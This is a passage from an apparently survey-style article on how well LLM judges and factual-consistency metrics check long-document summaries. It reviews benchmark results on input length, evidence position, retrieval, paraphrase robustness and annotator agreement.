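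| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.69 (2k) to 0.75 (4k) | 0.52 (16k) to 0.63 (2k) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.79 (16k) to 0.80 (4k) | 0.55 (4k) to 0.69 (16k) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.80 (4k) to 0.84 (2k) | 0.76 (4k) to 0.83 (16k) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.83 (4k) to 0.84 (2k) | 0.71 (8k) to 0.83 (2k) |

Accuracy averaged over all evidence positions was usually lower at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens than at 2,000. It fell most when the evidence was in the middle and recovered when the evidence came last. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, scored 0.79 to 0.82 with the evidence at the end.

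The two Qwen3 models did not follow the general trend. Their average accuracy dipped at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000. On FEVEROUS, Qwen3-32B scored 0.83 with the evidence in the middle of 16,000 tokens, as high as with no filler, so more text can't be the whole reason for its dip at 4,000. Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that the models' attention or training may behave differently at particular lengths, but did not test this.

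At every length, Llama-3.1-8B did worse with the evidence in the middle than with no evidence. Its lowest score, 0.46, is below the 0.50 it would have got by giving the same answer every time. Some of its responses may have contained no usable verdict, but the paper doesn't count these separately.

These figures may understate the effect of length on a consistency metric. The judges could answer many claims from memory. On ClimateFEVER, a set of claims about climate change, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.83 without evidence and 0.84 with it, so it could have ignored the evidence and scored almost as well. All the claims were also either supported or refuted, whereas a metric must reject claims that the document never mentions. And an article about llamas is probably easier to ignore than the rest of a contract when only one clause matters, as the results of Khan and T suggest.

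### Summaries of novels

*LongNovel* (2026) tests judges on real documents of up to 100,000 tokens, each made up of consecutive chapters from a Chinese or English book. The judge receives the text and a summary and rates their consistency from 0 to 5, where 3 or more counts as "consistent". Half of the summaries contain errors. Some errors are mistakes that language models made while summarising, and others were inserted by models told to add a particular kind of error. The table gives balanced accuracy.

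| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.740 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.775 | 0.735 | 0.640 | 0.680 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.755 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.590 | 0.575 | 0.597 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.588 | 0.598 | 0.547 | 0.517 |
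| Qwen3-8B | 0.568 | 0.608 | 0.533 | 0.480 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 0.545 | 0.505 | 0.450 | 0.480 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.505 | 0.510 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.500 | 0.392 | 0.420 | 0.310 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.525 | 0.077 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The paper reports that scores fall as texts get longer, and most of the judges fit that trend. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newest model in the test, did slightly better on long texts than on short ones. GPT-5.2's lower score at 100,000 tokens could easily be chance, because the two longest sets have only 100 summaries each and the 95% interval for that score runs from 0.65 to 0.82.

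Besides source length, the columns differ in their passages and in the target length of the summaries, which rises from 900 words to 1,500. A longer summary offers more chances to miss an error or raise a false alarm, so summary length may explain some of the decline.

### Wrong verdicts and missing verdicts

The zeros for Llama-3.1-8B are far worse than guessing, so they can't come from poor judgement alone. *LongNovel* counts a response as wrong if it contains no valid rating. The researchers read the model's invalid responses and found that it had either repeated itself or written a new summary of the novel. Its score therefore shows that it failed to do the task, but doesn't measure how well it can check a claim. A developer can detect such failures automatically and resend the request or switch models, whereas a wrong verdict in the right format is harder to notice.

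Splitting balanced accuracy into its two halves helps to tell these failures apart. The table shows results at 100,000 tokens.

| Judge | Consistent summaries accepted | Inconsistent summaries caught |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 36% |
| GLM-4-9B | 100% | 0% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 62% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% |

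GLM-4-9B got every consistent summary right and every inconsistent one wrong, so it may have rated them all as consistent. MiniCheck-7B probably failed to give a valid rating for many of the consistent summaries, since the paper attributes results well below chance to invalid responses. Rating a 1,500-word summary was also an unusual task for a model built to check single claims.

DeepSeek-V3 became more lenient as the text grew. It caught 58% of the inconsistent summaries at 16,000 tokens but only 36% at 100,000, while accepting slightly more of the consistent ones. A stricter cutoff on the rating scale might recover some of the loss, but the paper doesn't report the ROC AUC needed to tell. GPT-5.2 caught about as many inconsistent summaries at 100,000 tokens as at 16,000, but accepted 70% of the consistent ones, down from 80%.

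A judge can make mistakes even when it has the whole document. In a historical novel, an emperor sends 70,000 troops to one war and leads 40,000 to put down a rebellion elsewhere. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave full marks to a summary that said he suppressed the rebellion with 70,000 troops, even though this text was in the shortest set. A single passage about the rebellion would have contained only the correct figure.

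Reading the whole document should help most with errors that no single passage can reveal, such as events in the wrong order. These were among the hardest to find. GPT-5.2 identified 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the errors in chronology. Karpinska and colleagues found a similar pattern with 2024 models, which judged claims about novels much better when a single sentence could settle them than when they required reasoning over the whole book. A model with a large input limit can read the whole document but may still reason poorly across it.

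The scores above come from prompts that put the summary after the novel. Putting the summary first lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's balanced accuracy at 100,000 tokens from 0.67 to 0.48, while GPT-5.2 lost only three points, which is within the margin of error. At the same length, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score to 0.75 but lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 0.67 to 0.61.

Further training helped small models most. At 100,000 tokens, it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.48 to 0.76 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.58 to 0.72, even though no training text exceeded about 36,000 tokens. But the models may have partly learned to recognise who wrote each summary. In the 16,000-token test set, 64 of the 100 consistent summaries are human summaries that Gemini 3 Pro condensed, while other language models wrote or altered all the inconsistent ones. The training data was made the same way.

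### Retrieval with weak and strong judges

*LongNovel* also tested a method that checks the summary piece by piece:

1. Divide the summary into pieces of about 75 characters, keeping sentences whole, and the novel into blocks of 3,500 characters.
2. For each piece, use embeddings to find the most relevant part of the novel and select a window of blocks around it.
3. Have the judge rate the piece against this window.
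4. If the rating is 2 or lower, have the judge rate the piece again against the whole text.
5. Reject the summary if any piece fails both times.

The judge read large windows of text, an average of 36,000 to 38,000 tokens per request for the 64,000-token texts and about 59,000 for the 100,000-token texts.

| Judge | 64,000 tokens, whole text | 64,000, retrieval | 100,000, whole text | 100,000, retrieval |
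|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.680 | 0.510 | 0.670 | 0.500 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.740 | 0.750 |

With retrieval, DeepSeek-V3's performance fell to the level of guessing. The model accepted only 16% of the consistent summaries at 64,000 tokens and 8% at 100,000. GPT-5.2 gained one or two points from retrieval, too little to rule out chance.

Missing evidence can't explain DeepSeek-V3's false alarms, because the judge had been given the whole text before any piece's failure became final. The more likely cause is the number of verdicts per summary. If a summary has 20 pieces and errors are independent, a judge that accepts 91% of supported pieces passes only about 15% of consistent summaries, while one that accepts 99% passes 82%. Consistent with this explanation, DeepSeek-V3 did better when the pieces were larger. Splitting up a summary is therefore risky with a weak judge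 if one failed piece is enough to reject the whole summary.

### Changing the order of the documents

An ideal judge would give the same verdict however the source material is arranged. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2025) tests whether GPT-4o does this, using eight sets of human-labelled summaries. The average source length in each set ranges from 767 to 7,644 words. The sources are either groups of documents or single texts, some of which are divided into sections.

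Wan and colleagues found that GPT-4o had an average balanced accuracy of 64.1% when given the whole source at once, and 63.3% when given each document or section separately, with the highest score kept. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B also reached 63.3% with the second method, but only 59.6% with its usual fixed-size chunks. GPT-4o therefore handled the full source about as well as its parts, though neither method was very accurate.

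Wan and colleagues then rearranged the sources for five of the datasets, putting the documents most similar to the summary at the beginning, in the middle or at the end.

| Dataset | Original order | Most relevant first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics and other research papers (ArXiv) | 57.6% | 56.6% | 55.1% | 57.0% |
| Chemistry papers | 63.4% | 61.6% | 57.4% | 59.7% |
| Medical papers | 80.1% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 85.5% |
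| Groups of news articles (MultiNews) | 52.2% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Groups of news articles (DiverseSumm) | 57.4% | 55.0% | 55.4% | 56.5% |

Reordering the documents changed accuracy most on MultiNews, by 7.8 points, even though the original order there was random and shouldn't have mattered. But MultiNews has only 90 summaries, so as few as seven changed verdicts could account for the difference. Averaged over the five datasets, accuracy was 63.3% with the most relevant documents first, 61.7% with them in the middle and 63.1% with them last. The slight disadvantage of the middle position was not consistent across datasets. On the medical papers, every new order gave higher accuracy than the original.

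The experiment shows that the order of the documents can change GPT-4o's verdicts, but it only weakly supports the idea that evidence in the middle is harder to use. Wan and colleagues recommend scoring each document separately and keeping the highest score. This makes the result independent of the order and is almost as accurate, though it may work less well for claims that combine facts from several documents.

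More recent judges seem to cope fairly well with irrelevant documents. When Kumar and colleagues hid the source among ten unrelated documents, their judges' recall of errors fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues also found that a judge shown only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of its recall, which suggests that most errors in their data could be detected without reading the whole text.

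### The strongest models of late 2026

Most of the judges in these experiments are well behind the best models now available. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and GPT-5.2 has several successors. Their weaker results on long inputs therefore do not show how well GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5 would perform.

The newest models are much better at finding information in long texts. The MRCR test requires a model to pick out the right passage from eight similar ones in a long conversation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to one million tokens. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8% on the same ranges. Finding the right passage among similar ones is part of checking a claim, and weaker judges often fail at it. But MRCR doesn't test whether a model can detect a subtle error or a claim that has no support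 anywhere in the text.

Strong models also check claims well when the evidence is short. In *SciTrue*, Bao and Wang (2026) compared eleven models on claims about tables and figures in scientific papers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored highest on both tasks, with a top score of 97.7 on one. The comparison did not test the effect of evidence length.

Dilmegani's *VELC-Bench*, a test from July 2026, comes closer to the question. It gave models up to a million tokens of company reports and asked them to confirm or reject financial figures. For example, one true claim puts Adobe's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 at $6.40 billion, and the false version puts it at $7.92 billion. Claude Fable 5 judged 90% of the 50 true claims and 94% of the 50 false ones correctly. However, it searched an 850,000-token file with retrieval tools instead of reading it in one pass, so the result measures the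 model and its search tools together. The claims are also simple, since each depends on a single number.

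## Independent tests on documents of thousands of words

Most of the long-document results so far come from researchers who were introducing a metric and could choose datasets and settings that suited it. This bias is less likely in comparisons of existing metrics, but there are few of them, and they often use the same human labels.

### Agreement with human scores in 2022

In *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022) ran an early comparison on research papers and US government reports, which average more than 6,000 tokens. For each collection, they trained twelve summarisers, and three annotators checked 204 summaries sentence by sentence. A summary's human score is the share of its sentences that agree with the source, averaged over the annotators.

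The table gives the Pearson correlation between each metric and the human scores. A value of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

| Metric | Input | Research papers | Government reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore, trained on the same collection | document, up to 8,000 tokens | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| SummaC | single sentences | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| OpenIE (compares extracted facts) | document | 0.20 | 0.33 |
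| FactCC (trained classifier) | document | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| QUAL (question answering) | extract | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| FEQA (question answering) | extract | 0.06 | −0.08 |
| NLI model, end to end | extract | −0.08 | −0.14 |

None of the metrics follows the human scores closely. Even a correlation of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in them (0.51² = 0.26). The figures are also imprecise because the 204 summaries in each collection cover only 17 documents, as Koh and colleagues took all twelve summaries of each document they sampled.

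The last three rows are a poor test of the question-answering and end-to-end entailment metrics. These metrics have short input limits, so Koh and colleagues replaced the source with an extract, apparently the sentences that overlap most with a human-written summary. The extract therefore left out the evidence for true claims based on other sentences.

Metrics did much better when their underlying models had been trained on similar text. On government reports, BARTScore's correlation was 0.51 after training on such reports and 0.19 after training on research papers. On research papers, FEQA's correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.22 when it used a language model built for scientific text. Averaging BARTScore and SummaC gave correlations of 0.38 and 0.59, better than either alone, because they catch different mistakes. SummaC was good at detecting wrong names and information from outside the source,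 and BARTScore at detecting sentences linked in the wrong way.

### Eleven systems on four datasets

Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, compared eleven systems on four sets of labelled summaries:

- DiverSumm, in which 293 of the summaries labelled by Koh and colleagues reappear
- 80 machine summaries of science fiction stories and medical papers from Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*
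- 200 summaries of US bills and medical papers, labelled by lawyers and doctors
- 980 summaries from UniSumEval, which covers reports, medical papers, stories, interviews and meetings

The study is not fully independent, since four of the eleven systems use the discourse method that Zhong and Litman introduced earlier. It also leaves out question-answering metrics, on the grounds that the older models these metrics use can't process long texts.

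The table gives balanced accuracy on single summary sentences. InfUsE is an NLI metric that scores each claim against a growing set of retrieved sentences. FineSurE is a prompt that has a language model explain its verdict and name the type of error. The last two rows describe the datasets.

| System | DiverSumm | LongEval | Bills and medical papers | UniSumEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfUsE | 68.0% | 72.9% | 63.0% | 61.5% |
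| AlignScore | 68.7% | 72.2% | 66.1% | 61.9% |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 68.4% | 77.9% | 58.8% | 61.2% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 70.3% | 87.9% | 60.1% | 71.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70.5% | 88.5% | 60.3% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 88.7% | 61.5% | 75.9% |
| FineSurE | 76.7% | 84.6% | 64.9% | 77.2% |
| Bespoke with discourse method | 75.9% | 86.2% | 66.1% | 68.4% |
| *Average source length (words)* | 2,008–4,407 | 3,888–7,457 | 1,681–1,797 | 978–6,296 |
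| *Annotator agreement* | 0.52 | 0.53–0.74 | 0.11–0.17 | 0.60 |

Systems built on larger language models did better than the three smaller checkers on every set except those of bills and medical papers. Both general-purpose judges are now old, so newer ones may well do better.

Source length doesn't predict accuracy on these four datasets. Most systems scored highest on LongEval, which has the longest sources, and several scored lowest on the bills and medical papers, which are among the shortest. Accuracy follows annotator agreement more closely. Uncertain labels would lower measured accuracy, but four datasets that differ in many other ways can't establish a pattern.

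### Whole summaries and pooled collections

A system that judges sentences well should also rank whole summaries well. Zhong and Litman checked this by ranking the eleven systems on both tasks. The two rankings agreed on LongEval (a rank correlation of 0.86) and UniSumEval (0.72), but not on DiverSumm (−0.11). Zhong and Litman suggest that the mismatch arises where few sentences are wrong.

Their breakdown by collection points to another cause, which they do not discuss. DiverSumm pools government reports with research papers, which can distort ROC AUC, as in the length bins of *TRUE*:

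| System | Pooled | Government reports | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 0.881 | 0.746 | 0.772 |
| GPT-4o | 0.825 | 0.684 | 0.790 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.619 | 0.796 | 0.748 |

Koh and colleagues found errors in 81% of the summaries of government reports and 35% of those of research papers. Pooling the two sets therefore favors any system that gives summaries of research papers higher scores overall. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B presumably gives them lower scores, since it ranks near the bottom on the pooled data but beats GPT-4o by 11 points on government reports. The advantage of the large models is better supported on UniSumEval, where GPT-4o beats all three smaller checkers within each of the five collections.

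### Continuous scores and binary labels

Benchmarks of short summaries usually label each summary consistent or inconsistent. For long summaries this discards a lot of information, because a 15-sentence summary with one error gets the same label as one with 15 errors. Zhong and Litman compared these binary labels with a continuous score, the share of a summary's sentences that the source supports.

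System rankings by AUC on binary labels and by correlation with continuous scores were nearly identical on UniSumEval (0.99) and similar on DiverSumm (0.89), but unrelated on the other two datasets. Nearly every summary in LongEval contains an error. The published AUCs imply that only five of its 80 summaries are fully consistent, so a system's score for a single summary can change its AUC by up to 0.20. Zhong and Litman recommend continuous scores unless most sentences in a dataset are wrong.

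Binary labels also make balanced accuracy misleading here. The study averages the sentence scores and accepts a summary if the average exceeds 0.5, but a summary is labeled correct only if every sentence is. A summary with a single error can therefore pass even when the system has found the error. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on DiverSumm summaries was only 53.2%, despite an AUC of 0.825, and much of that gap must come from the threshold.

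### False alarms and newer summaries

Few sentences in modern summaries are wrong, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many incorrect flags. In UniSumEval, 392 of 5,299 sentences carry an error label. FineSurE flagged 1,129 sentences and AlignScore 904. The recall Zhong and Litman report for each error type implies that FineSurE caught about 73% of the errors and AlignScore 39%, so about one in four of FineSurE's flags was correct and one in six of AlignScore's.

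The model that wrote the summary mattered as well. The table gives correlations with human scores on UniSumEval, grouped by the kind of summariser.

| System | Older models (BART, T5) | Open language models | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

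All three groups summarise documents from the same five collections, so source length is unlikely to explain the fall. Stronger models make subtler mistakes. For example, one story opens with Starrett Blade trapped by the space pirate Devil Garrett, and a GPT-3.5 summary calls Blade a space pirate too. The story reveals only later that Blade hunts pirates, and most systems missed the error. Stronger models also make fewer mistakes, which leaves little variation in the human scores for any metric to match.

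### Rewriting summaries without changing their meaning

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested metrics without human labels. If a rewrite keeps a summary's meaning, its consistency score should stay the same. They used human-written summaries from three sources:

| Dataset | Summaries | Average source (tokens) |
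|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY (science fiction stories) | 260 | 6,131 |
| LexAbSumm (European human rights judgments) | 351 | 10,840 |
| ScholarQABench (groups of computer science papers) | 100 | 14,652 |

GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways: paraphrasing it, simplifying its sentences, replacing words with synonyms, reducing its vocabulary, condensing it, adding negations meant to cancel out, and inserting an unrelated sentence from the source. Most of the metrics scored each summary sentence against retrieved passages, as LongDocFACTScore does, but the 7B version of MiniCheck could take the full document as input.

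The table shows average scores on the legal set. UniEval uses a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about a summary's quality.

| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Simplified | Condensed | Source sentence added | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
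| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

Using synonyms or a smaller vocabulary changed every metric's average score by 0.04 or less, except BARTScore's. But AlignScore's average dropped from 0.52 to 0.38 on paraphrases, and SummaC-ZS averaged 0.47 on simplified summaries and 0.32 on condensed ones. A developer using SummaC-ZS to compare two equally faithful summarisers could therefore choose the one with the simpler style. Scores changed less on the stories and least on the computer science papers, where several papers may repeat the same fact.

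Two of the rewrites are weaker tests than they seem. An inserted source sentence is fully supported, so it should raise the summary's average score. Legal summaries average 4.2 sentences, and adding one with a perfect score would raise SummaC-ZS from 0.38 to (4.2 × 0.38 + 1) / 5.2 = 0.50, close to the observed 0.48. MiniCheck is the exception, because its score fell.

The negated summaries often change the meaning. Mujahid and colleagues used an NLI model to compare every rewrite with its original. The model found contradictions in 54% to 68% of the negated sentences, depending on the dataset, and in at most 5% of the others. They argue that a negated sentence can seem to contradict its original even when the summary as a whole keeps its meaning, and they note that only human checking could settle this. However, one of their published examples reverses the original claim that the choice of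 model depends mainly on the physical problem.

A negated sentence that is false should get a low score. On the legal set, the NLI model flagged 56% of negated sentences. If those were all false and scored zero, MiniCheck's average would fall from 0.84 to 0.37, near the observed 0.40. The steep drops in MiniCheck's and UniEval's scores may therefore partly reflect correct scoring of false sentences. AlignScore's result on the stories is more worrying, because its average rose from 0.18 to 0.20 even though the NLI model flagged 68% of the negated sentences.

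Stability is therefore not enough to recommend a metric. A program that gave every summary 0.8 would pass all seven tests.

### Neighbouring sentences raise the scores

The same study varied how much text surrounds each retrieved sentence. On the legal set, average scores for the original summaries changed as follows:

| Metric | Sentence alone | One neighbour on each side | Two neighbours on each side |
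|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| MiniCheck | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| UniEval | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| BARTScore | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

SummaC probably gained so little because it still scores each sentence separately, so a neighbouring sentence helps only if it supports the claim by itself. AlignScore reads the five sentences together and can combine a legal finding with the reasons given in nearby sentences.

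Mujahid and colleagues describe the higher scores as an improvement, but without labels nobody can tell whether accuracy rose. An average mixes the scores of supported and unsupported claims. Suppose that 80% of the claims are supported. Both of these invented outcomes match AlignScore's averages:

| | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence alone | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
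| With neighbours, outcome A | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| With neighbours, outcome B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

In outcome A, the metric separates true claims from false ones much better than before. In outcome B, it barely separates them, because the extra text has raised the scores of false claims too. Some real gain is likely, since the summaries are human-written and most of their claims are probably true. But the set has too few false claims to measure how often the metric would score them as consistent. Changing a name or number in each summary and scoring both versions would be an easy way to test this.

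### Scores for broad claims

Mujahid and colleagues also asked whether metrics have trouble with claims that condense a lot of text. They measured the breadth of a claim *s* as its average similarity to all *n* sentences *dᵢ* of the source, using embeddings:

breadth(*s*) = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ cos(*s*, *dᵢ*)

Scores on the legal judgments fell as breadth increased, and scores on the stories fell less. AlignScore and BARTScore declined most steeply, while MiniCheck and UniEval stayed fairly stable. On the computer science papers, many metrics gave broad claims higher scores, perhaps because several papers made the same point.

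These trends show that scores depend on the kind of claim, which matters to anyone who applies one threshold to all claims. Mujahid and colleagues also conclude that metrics are less reliable on broad claims. This may be true, since evidence for such claims is often scattered and most of the metrics received only a few passages. But broad claims may also contain more interpretation that the source doesn't support, and then they should score lower. And if scores fell equally for true and false broad claims, the metric would still rank them equally well. Deciding between these explanations requires human labels for narrow and broad claims, with a separate AUC for each group.

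### Why human labels are scarce

Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on long summaries, published from 2018 to 2022. In 118 of them, nobody had checked long machine summaries by hand. Of the other 44 papers, 12 reported how well their annotators agreed, and two released the raw labels. Reporting has remained poor. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) manually reviewed 284 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that many leave out who judged the text and how.

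Annotating summaries of long documents is slow and needs skill. Nearly all the annotators Krishna and colleagues questioned thought it necessary to read the whole source first. Annotators took a median of 116 seconds for each of the first five clauses of a summary but 41 seconds per clause overall, because they sped up as they got to know the document. Highlighting likely evidence made no overall difference to speed or accuracy. In a screening test, crowdworkers answered 62% of questions correctly, compared with 90% for freelancers with professional writing experience.

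Labels are so scarce that researchers reuse them. Wan and colleagues took four of their eight datasets from the summaries that Koh and colleagues and Krishna and colleagues labelled. When these comparisons agree, it is partly because they share labels.

### How far annotators agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

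If two annotators agree on 90% of sentences and each marks half of the sentences as errors, chance agreement is 50% and κ is 0.80. If each marks only 10%, still with 90% agreement, chance agreement rises to 82% (0.9² + 0.1²) and κ falls to 0.44. Rare errors therefore lower κ even when annotators seldom disagree, which may partly explain the very low values on the bills and medical papers.

In Krishna and colleagues' study, agreement between annotators (κ) was 0.74 for clauses about stories and 0.53 for clauses about medical papers. All three annotators gave the same answer for 82% of the story clauses and 74% of the medical ones. They were less consistent when they rated whole summaries. On a 100-point scale, their scores for a story summary had an average standard deviation of 18.5 points when they rated it as a whole, and 6.8 when they judged every clause and averaged the results. Part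 of the difference arises because individual mistakes partly cancel in an average.

There is little direct evidence that length reduces agreement between annotators. Koh and colleagues measured a κ of 0.52, with 84% of judgements matching the majority, and cite 0.58 and 91% for an earlier study of short articles that used the same error types. Agreement was lower on the long documents, as expected, but the difference is small and the studies used different annotators.

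### What label errors do to measured accuracy

Even careful annotators make mistakes. When Krishna and colleagues inserted errors into human-written summaries, their annotators judged 93% of clauses correctly. The table shows the balanced accuracy a perfect metric would appear to have if one such annotator labeled a dataset and was wrong on 7% of the supported sentences and 7% of the unsupported ones.

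| Sentences truly unsupported | Wrong labels among "inconsistent" | Wrong labels among "consistent" | Perfect metric's measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% | 0.93 |
| 30% | 15% | 3% | 0.91 |
| 7% | 50% | 1% | 0.75 |

The annotator is equally careful in every row, but when only 7% of sentences are unsupported, half of the "inconsistent" labels are false alarms about the other 93%. The same annotation effort therefore gives a noisier test as summarisers improve. This may have contributed to the near-zero correlations for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 summaries.

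A majority vote of three annotators helps considerably. If their mistakes were independent, the vote would be wrong on only 1.4% of sentences and the last figure would rise to 0.92. Real annotators tend to make mistakes on the same difficult sentences, so the benefit is smaller. Zhong and Litman examined the 200 DiverSumm sentences that systems most often got wrong. Annotators had marked 177 of them as free of errors, but many of those labels were doubtful. For example, one sentence marked as error-free breaks off after the words "the implications of".

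Random label errors lower every metric's measured accuracy but don't change their ranking. On long documents, though, a tired annotator may miss the same paragraph as a metric that checks only a few passages. Both will then label a true claim as inconsistent, so the metric's mistake will count as correct, and the right answer from a better metric that found the paragraph will count as wrong.
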